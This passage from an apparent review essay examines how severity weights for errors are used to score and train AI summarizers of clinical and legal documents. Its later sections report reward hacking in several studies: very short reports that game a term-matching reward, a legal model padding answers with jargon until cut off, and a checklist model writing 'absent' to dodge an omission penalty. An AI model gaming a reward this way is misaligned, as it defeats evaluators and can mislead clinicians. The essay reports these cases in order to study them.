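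For the third test, the team rewrote four reports at five levels of severity, from a change of style to a report that contradicts itself. Every score they tested rose between the second level, minor factual slips, and the third, a single dangerous error, and rose again between three dangerous errors and a contradiction. The minor slips changed more of the text than the single dangerous error did, so scores that measure similarity were higher for the more harmful version.

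Four reports are too few for firm conclusions, and the study is older than CRIMSON and RadMatch. But a hospital could easily run the same test on any score before relying on it. It could take a few real summaries, add a misspelling to one copy of each and a tenfold overdose to another, and check whether the score rates the overdose as worse.

### Hand-set weights in other medical scores

Most developers choose severity weights by judgment. *LCDS* (2025), a system that writes discharge summaries, has a scoring manual under which human reviewers deduct 3 points out of 100 for a wrong admission or discharge date, 10 for leaving out a key part of the diagnosis and 15 for confusing a benign tumour with a malignant one. A summary that told a cancer patient's family doctor that the tumour was benign could therefore score 85. The order of these deductions is sensible, but the ratios between them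 are too small.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 point for meeting a criterion, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. Compared with meeting the criterion, an error therefore lowers the score by 1.5 points and an omission by 1, regardless of what the error or omission is about.

Some scores weight words without checking whether the statements are true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) searches medical answers for risky language, such as changes of dose or advice not to see a doctor, and weights each category by hand. It states that a higher score means only that an answer contains more of this language. A correct instruction to halve a dose would raise the score as much as an incorrect one.

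A weighted total can also hide a complete failure on one kind of case. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could check proposed lung cancer treatments. The team's own rule-based program got a safety score of 92.4 out of 100, and GPT-4o with a checklist got 90.1. But GPT-4o misjudged all 60 treatments that were suitable only with a caveat, for example because the patient was very frail, approving 31 outright and rejecting the other 29. The rule-based program got 93% of these cases right.

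The gap in the totals was small because missing such a caveat had a weight of only 0.05. GPT-4o lost about 2.6 points under that heading for approving 31 of the 60 treatments. Ashrafi and colleagues raised and lowered each weight by 0.05, and the ranking stayed the same. That check is useful, but it can't show whether the weight for dropped caveats is high enough.

Different settings may need different weights. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned score with six parts, one of which covers patient safety. An emergency department could give more weight to safety and missed findings, and a cancer clinic could give more to precise descriptions. Varying the weights this way is reasonable, but it would also let a company choose weights that suit its own product. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results would prevent this.

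### Weighted rubrics in law

Legal evaluators use severity weights too, but mostly for answers and advice. The legal AI company Harvey created BigLaw Bench in 2024. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024), an answer earns points for each required item it includes, based on the item's importance to the task, and loses points for errors such as hallucinations. The score is the net total divided by the maximum number of positive points.

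The deductions reflect how much work a lawyer would need to do to correct the errors, not how much harm the errors could cause. Deleting an invented precedent takes a minute, but leaving it in a brief could lead to a fine. Harvey's *expanding big law bench* reports that base models' scores rose from about 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation. The remaining 10% could be missing detail or wrong deadlines, and the difference matters a great deal to a client.

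*PRBench* (2025) comes closer to weighting errors by their consequences. Legal and financial experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Errors that make an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical" get −8 to −10, and other significant errors get −4 to −7. An error in the worst group therefore counts at most two and a half times as much as the mildest "significant" one.

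*PLawBench* (2026) gives an automatic zero for the worst errors. In its criteria for questions about the facts of a case, an answer loses 1 or 2 points for one or two typing mistakes, but loses every point for suggesting that someone backdate a contract or for treating speculation as fact. A similar rule for deposition summaries would give a zero to any summary that presented a lawyer's accusation as the witness's admission.

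Law examiners have long used rules like this. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes "cardinal errors", any one of which can fail an exam answer. Examiners disagree about which errors should count as cardinal, so the literature recommends listing them in advance. An AI judge may still not apply the list. In a Polish study, an AI judge had the examining committee's criteria and model solution, yet gave almost full marks to draft judgments that the committee had failed for cardinal errors.

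Tests of legal summaries are simpler, and neither *ExpertLongBench* (2025) nor *Nyay-Darpan* (2025) grades an error by how much it could harm the client. *ExpertLongBench* has a 26-item checklist for case summaries, and an evaluator marks each item yes or no. If every item counts equally, a summary loses as much for leaving out the type of lawyer involved as for leaving out the facts behind the case. *Nyay-Darpan* scores summaries of Indian consumer disputes on eight measures that legal experts recommended, including factual accuracy and whether the issues appear in a numbered list.

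### One number or several?

A single number makes it easy to compare systems. The main objection is that enough small errors can add up to a large one. If a misspelling has a weight of 1 and a fatal dose has a weight of 25, a summary with 26 misspellings scores worse than one whose only error is a fatal dose.

Some scores have limits to prevent this. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that converts documents into structured data, caps the total deduction for minor errors at 15 points out of 100. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a test of AI-simulated patients, caps the score at 2 out of 5 after any severe error. Under the second rule, a summary with a fatal dose could not get a good score, however well the rest was written.

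These limits have two drawbacks. If any severe error means a zero, a summary with one severe error scores the same as a summary with ten. A mistaken label also distorts the score more. If a judge wrongly called errors significant as often as RadMatch did, about one automatic zero in five would be undeserved.

Some evaluators report serious errors separately. *First, do NOHARM* gives the share of cases in which a model's advice could cause severe harm. That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, while doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. The health checkup study records critical failures separately so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them. *FieldGuide* (2026), which tests AI answers about large collections of documents, counts severe, moderate and minor errors separately. For example, a fabricated event is severe and a wrong page number is minor.

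Rare errors are another reason to keep the counts separate. Suppose a system makes one minor error in every summary and a critical error in one summary out of 100, on average. With weights of 1 and 25, it should get about 125 penalty points on a test of 100 summaries. But there is a 37% chance that the test includes no critical errors, for a total of 100, and a 26% chance that it includes at least two, for a total of 150 or more. Whether the system beats a rival with 120 minor errors and no critical ones would therefore depend on chance. Readers couldn't see this from the total alone, but if the report listed one critical error in 100 summaries, they could see how little evidence there was about the critical error rate.

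I would report the number of critical errors first, with a confidence interval, and use the weighted total only to compare systems whose critical error rates are similar. I would also state the ratio at which the ranking would reverse, so that a hospital can judge the result without accepting anyone else's weights. For Asgari and colleagues' prompts, I would report that prompt 11 is better unless a major hallucination is worse than ten major omissions.

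## Should models be trained on severity-weighted errors?

Developers can use a severity-weighted score to train models as well as to compare them. In training, the weights change what the model writes, so badly chosen weights could do more damage than they would in a ranking. A few teams have trained models this way, mostly to write reports on medical images, but none has shown that the weights themselves improved the results.

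### How a weight enters training

In supervised fine-tuning, a model sees a source document with a good summary and learns to predict the summary one token at a time. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and a developer can weight each token's part of it:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log p_t$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token and *w* is the token's weight. The "not" in "not allergic" could have a weight of 25 and most other words a weight of 1. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used weights for a different purpose in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. Their model writes a long chain of legal reasoning and then a short answer, and they averaged the loss over each part separately so that the reasoning didn't dominate the loss because of its length. Similarly, a single dose in a 400-word summary has little effect on the loss if every token has the same weight.

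The main limitation is that good examples contain no errors to penalise. A weight can make the model copy "not" more reliably, but it can't teach the model how harmful an invented allergy would be.

Preference training shows a model two summaries of the same source and teaches it to favour the better one. A developer can give more weight to pairs that differ by a severe error, but first has to decide which summary is better. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), an AI judge compared summaries by two models, Llama and Med42, for 200 hospital admissions. In 135 admissions, the judge had a clear view of both which summary omitted less and which had less extra material, counting only content that the record supported. In 102 of those 135, it favoured one model on omissions and the other on extra material. A developer worried about omissions and one worried about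 clutter would therefore label about three-quarters of these pairs in opposite ways.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes the better drafts more likely. A more severe error means a larger deduction from the reward. Most of the studies in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each draft's reward *r* with those of other drafts for the same source:

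$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a draft more likely if its advantage, *A*, is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation of the drafts' scores can cancel the severity weights. In this invented example, the model writes eight drafts, and a draft loses 1 point for a misspelling and 25 for a tenfold overdose.

| Errors in the eight drafts | *A* for the misspelled draft | *A* for the overdose draft |
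|---|---|---|
| One misspelling | −2.65 | |
| One overdose | | −2.65 |
| One of each, in separate drafts | +0.27 | −2.64 |
| One of each, with equal weights | −1.73 | −1.73 |

When an overdose is the only error among the eight drafts, training discourages it no more strongly than it would a lone misspelling. The weight matters only when both errors appear among the same eight drafts, and then training makes the misspelled draft more likely, because the overdose lowers the average score so much that the misspelled draft is above it. Leaving out the division by the spread of the scores would fix the first problem but not the second.

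### When to state an uncertain fact

A summarizer may be unsure of a fact because the patient's answer was hard to hear or because two notes conflict. Suppose the model thinks the fact has a probability *p* of being true. If a false statement costs *F* and omitting a true fact costs *M*, stating the fact has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pM*. Stating it is better when

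$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a false statement and an omission are equally bad, the model should state anything to which it assigns a probability above 50%. If an omission is four times as bad as a false statement (*F* = 1, *M* = 4), the threshold falls to 20%. Up to four out of five statements near that threshold would be false.

Using one ratio to weight every omission against an invented fact is too crude, because the harm depends on the fact and the patient. Penalizing omissions more heavily might be sensible for a penicillin allergy, but not for the aspirin allergy that an AI scribe invented for a patient with chest pain.

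The model could also write "possible penicillin allergy, answer unclear". Suppose this costs *C*, mostly the reader's time to check, whether or not the allergy is real. Marking the uncertainty is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{C}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{C}{F}$$

With *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and *C* = 0.2, the model should leave out facts that are less than 5% likely to be true, mark those between 5% and 80% as uncertain, and state the rest plainly. The option to mark facts as uncertain therefore raises the threshold for a plain statement from 20% to 80%.

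*C* can't be zero, or the model would do best by marking everything as uncertain. If *C* is above 0.8 in this example, marking is never worthwhile. The calculation assumes the reader checks every marked fact, which becomes less likely as the summary gets longer.

### RadHiera's severity-aware reward

*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) trains a small model to write chest X-ray reports from the images. One part of the reward covers the impression. For each condition, the model gains *w* points for correctly reporting it and loses *w* for missing or inventing it. Dangerous conditions such as pneumothorax have a larger *w*, but the paper doesn't give the values.

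The threshold formula gives one-third for every condition, whatever its weight *w*. Reporting a condition that is present adds *w* to the reward and omitting it subtracts *w*, a difference of 2*w*, while a false alarm subtracts *w*. This part of the reward pushes the model to get dangerous conditions right, but not to report a possible pneumothorax at a lower probability than a possible minor finding. That would require separate weights for misses and false alarms.

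Du and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The base reward covers language and general medical accuracy. The consistency reward requires every diagnosis in the impression to appear in the findings.

| Training | F1 for diagnoses in the impression |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.332 |
| Base reward | 0.368 |
| Base and severity rewards | 0.359 |
| Base and consistency rewards | 0.368 |
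| All three | **0.394** |

Adding the severity reward raised F1 by 0.026 when the consistency reward was also present, but lowered it slightly when it wasn't. Du and colleagues didn't test the same reward with equal weights, so any benefit could come from rewarding correct diagnoses in the impression rather than from weighting them by severity. They also don't report results for the dangerous conditions separately, so we can't tell whether the model missed fewer of them.

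### G-CARL's weighted checklists

In *G-CARL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain medical reports to patients, using 2,200 cases from online consultations, and tested them on another 250. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a checklist for each case, and clinicians revised it. Essential items have weights of 4 or 5, important ones 2 or 3, and optional ones 1 or 2. "Pitfalls", such as ignoring the patient's main concern, subtract 1 or 2 points. The checklist reward is the points earned minus those lost to pitfalls, divided by the total weight of the positive items, with a minimum of zero.

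For example, if a checklist has one item of weight 5, one of 3 and one of 2, an answer that misses only the essential item scores 0.5. With equal weights it would score 0.67.

A separate reward checks whether each medical claim is supported and relevant, but it weights all claims equally. Calling severe anaemia "mild", as one of the comparison models did, would therefore count the same as a trivial factual error. The pitfalls mostly concern communication, so they don't correct for this.

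GPT-5.2 judged the overall quality of explanations by versions of an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1.626 |
| Trained without the checklist reward | 1.748 |
| Trained with one fixed rubric for every case | 1.786 |
| Full method | **1.829** |

The checklists helped, but this study also lacked a version with equal weights. The fixed rubric differs from the checklists in both criteria and weights, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The study's measure of checklist coverage counts essential and optional items equally, so it can't show whether the weights led the model to cover more of the essential ones.

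The evidence is better for including clinical errors in the reward in some form. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found that errors in chest X-ray reports fell steadily during training when the reward included a count of clinical errors, and stagnated when it didn't. Severity weights would have to do better than such a count. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with equal weights and once with severity weights, and compare the number of severe errors.

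### What happened when omissions had a cost

An October 2026 study of chest X-rays shows how a penalty for omissions can fail. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues trained a model to read an X-ray and fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings. A second model, the checker, was given only the checklist and decided whether it supported a sentence from a radiology report. The first model earned 1 point if the checker's answer matched the label for the X-ray, and 0 otherwise.

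During training, the software recorded every unmentioned finding as absent, so leaving out a finding carried no separate penalty. The model listed an average of 10.4 findings before training and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after three separate training runs. In the run that averaged 7.6, the rate at which an independent checker rejected correct sentences on new patients rose by 9.9 percentage points, compared with changes of +1.8 and −1.5 points in the other runs.

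The team then retrained the model with a penalty equal to a quarter of the fraction of findings it left out, so omitting three of the 12 lowered the score by 0.0625 points. In all three new runs, the model listed every finding on every validation checklist. But the checklists were not detectably better at distinguishing X-rays with a finding from those without it.

The penalty applied when the model didn't mention a finding, so the model could avoid it by writing "absent" whether or not that was true. A similar penalty for visit notes without an allergy entry could teach an AI scribe to write "no known allergies" when nobody had asked. That would be more dangerous than a blank, which might at least prompt the next doctor to ask. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest separate rewards for correctly stating that a finding is present and correctly stating that it is absent.

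They also found that AI checkers differ in how they treat findings that a checklist doesn't mention. When a sentence correctly said such a finding was absent, acceptance rates across eight checkers ranged from 1.0% to 97.0%. Using a different checker could therefore train the model to handle omissions differently, even with the same weights.

### Clinical notes and legal documents

No published study seems to have trained a model to summarize clinical notes, hospital stays or legal documents with a reward that weights errors by severity. The closest is *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026), which covers notes of Thai outpatient visits. In its method, a model lists the facts in a conversation, assigns each fact one of six levels of clinical significance, and then writes the note. The top levels are for facts that affect the diagnosis or treatment, and the lowest is "irrelevant".

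The training reward gives credit for assigning the right significance level, but no extra credit for including a more significant fact in the note. It also penalizes confusing the highest level with the lowest no more than confusing two neighbouring levels. The significance labels already exist, so weighting omissions by them would be an easy next step.

The new rewards had little effect on the share of important facts included in the notes. On 44 real consultations, a small model trained with them included 72.1% of the important facts, compared with 71.8% when the reward covered only completeness and factual support. The method raised the share much more when used as a prompt for GPT-5.4, from 64.3% to 74.6%, but the gains aren't directly comparable because the models are different.

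Other teams reward accuracy or usefulness. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) combines factual support and completeness in one reward. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses detected hallucinations to guide preference training. *RASPER* (2026) trains a model to write summaries of discharge notes that help predict patients' outcomes. This is closer to measuring consequences, but a fact can matter without predicting outcomes well. A patient's age may help predict death far better than a penicillin allergy does, yet omitting the allergy is more dangerous.

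In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to build rewards for Chinese legal answers. One reward is the unweighted average of four scores, each from 0 to 1, for the parties, facts, statutes and decision. An answer that reversed the decision but got everything else right could score 0.75. If applied to case digests, the same reward would penalize a reversed ruling no more than a complete failure to identify the parties.

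### Weighted sums and vetoes

If the reward is a weighted sum, an output's good qualities can make up for a dangerous error. A veto prevents this by giving any output with a serious failure a fixed low reward. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a model that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, which is a different task from summarization.

An AI judge scored each of the model's replies from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. A negative safety score set the reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy set it to −0.75. Otherwise the reward was a weighted average of the eight scores, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The weights ranged from 1.0 for safety to 0.5 for empathy. Without the rule for negative safety scores, a reply with the worst possible safety score and perfect scores for everything else would have earned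 0.68.

When Lai and colleagues removed the veto, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, the same as when they removed the whole reward for individual replies. The score for referring emergencies fell from 54.44 to 52.72. If the shares refer to the 500 test cases, the number of unsafe replies rose from four to nine, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also used its own AI evaluator to judge which replies were unsafe. The comparison is weak evidence for vetoes, though it is the most direct one available.

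A veto on hallucinations alone would also discourage the model from stating uncertain facts. If the penalty is 100 for a false statement and 4 for an omission, the threshold for including a fact rises to 96% confidence. The model would then leave out an allergy to which it assigned a 90% probability, unless the veto also covered dangerous omissions. A veto also provides no training signal when every draft triggers it, because GRPO learns only from differences in score between drafts. A model that often makes severe errors may need graded penalties before a veto becomes useful.

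### Rare errors provide little signal

The errors with the largest weights may be too rare for the model to learn from. If one draft in 1,000 contains a fatal dose and the model writes eight drafts per source, only about 0.8% of sources will produce such a draft, however large the error's weight. In the checklist study, the reward provided a useful signal in 42–48% of groups of drafts about fluid in or around the lungs, but in only 2–4% of those about pneumothorax, lung lesions and fractures.

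Developers can partly solve this by choosing the training data. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), all the drafts in a group had the same reward in 35.5% of cases. Selecting a more diverse 20% of the data lowered that share to 16.9%. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives more weight to rare findings. This helps only when the rare findings are also dangerous, and some, such as a cervical rib, are usually harmless.

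Preference training may suit rare errors better, because a developer can insert a wrong dose into a good summary instead of waiting for the model to make the mistake. But the inserted errors need to resemble real ones. A large weight also increases the effect of any mistakes in the severity labels, however the developer finds the severe examples.

### Models can exploit the reward

A model may earn a high reward without writing better summaries. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewarding a model for matching the medical terms and relationships in a reference report led to very short reports that scored higher on that measure but on none of the others.

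In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward, which favored citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model wrote until it reached the length limit, which may have cut off the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk also argue mathematically that giving no answer is the best strategy under such a reward if missing answers carry no penalty.

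Severity weights could produce something similar in summaries. If training penalizes false statements heavily but doesn't penalize vagueness, the model can avoid the penalty by writing "the patient may have some allergies." And if an AI judge misses most omissions, as in some of the tests described earlier, training against that judge could teach the model to leave things out.

One defence is to measure progress with a scorer not used in training, as Vosoughi and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues add one extra reward at a time, such as a check that cited statutes exist. When results on separate test questions stop improving, they drop that reward and return to the best saved version of the model. This can stop a bad reward from doing more damage, but only if the test detects the problem, and a test that counts all errors equally might not.

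### Minor errors may become more common

Training that focuses on severe errors could also make minor ones more common. In the GRPO example, a misspelled draft received a positive signal because another draft contained an overdose. Each misspelling may be harmless, but a doctor who keeps finding them may stop trusting the tool, even when it is right about something important.

A model trained with little weight on minor errors may make more of them. There is no direct evidence of this for summaries, but Doctor-R1 reports a suggestive result. Setting the weights for empathy and humility to zero lowered the empathy score from 4.39 to 3.88 out of 5 and the communication score from 47.16 to 39.40. Developers can respond by keeping a small penalty for minor errors and counting them separately during training. Some increase in minor errors may be acceptable in exchange for fewer dangerous ones,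 but developers should know how large it is.

### Different readers need different weights

A model trained with one set of weights may suit an emergency doctor but not a family doctor. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, tested a possible solution for chest X-ray reports. Part of their reward is

$$R = \lambda P + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

where *P* is the share of reported abnormalities that are correct and *Q* is the share of actual abnormalities that the report includes. The team varied λ at random during training and also gave its value to the model. A user can then set it when requesting a report. As λ rose, the model reported fewer false abnormalities but missed more real ones. At 0.3, the setting with the best F1, 50.5% of the abnormalities it reported were correct and it found 65.6% of those present.

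A hospital could use a low λ for screening and a high one for confirming a diagnosis, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold for stating a fact. But the same λ applies to all abnormalities, so a user couldn't ask the model to be cautious about omitting allergies and strict about dates. G-CARL's checklists can make such distinctions, but clinicians have to review every checklist, and the priorities in them are fixed once training ends.

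### Prompts and checks after training

Changing the prompt is much easier than retraining, and in the Tortus audit it greatly changed the number of major omissions. However, telling a model how much worse one error is than another may not work, as the diabetes study with four open models showed. A prompt can instead ask the model to list the important facts before writing, as in ASCRIBE, which doesn't require the model to apply a numerical ratio.

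Software can also correct a summary after the model has written it. *AgenticSum* (2026) compared ordinary AI summaries with versions revised by its system. On a five-point scale, reviewers' average rating for hallucinations fell from 3.74 to 1.91 for psychiatric notes, from 3.91 to 2.09 for heart and lung notes, and from 4.13 to 1.96 for cancer notes. The improvement is large, but each reviewer saw only three cases, and the scale measured the extent of hallucination rather than the harm the errors could do.

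A final check can block unsafe summaries, for example any in which a dose differs from the medication list. The hospital can set the rule and change it when it causes too many false alarms. Omissions are harder to catch this way, as the low detection rates of Fox and colleagues' fact-checking tools showed.

Checks add time and computation to every summary, whereas a trained model needs nothing extra, so training is most attractive for small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Kalavantavanich and colleagues trained a small model whose best version included 77.9% of the important facts in the 44 consultations, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5.4 with the best prompt. But 10.4% of the statements in the small model's notes lacked support in the transcript, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.4. Which notes are safer therefore depends on how harmful the unsupported statements and the missing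 facts are.
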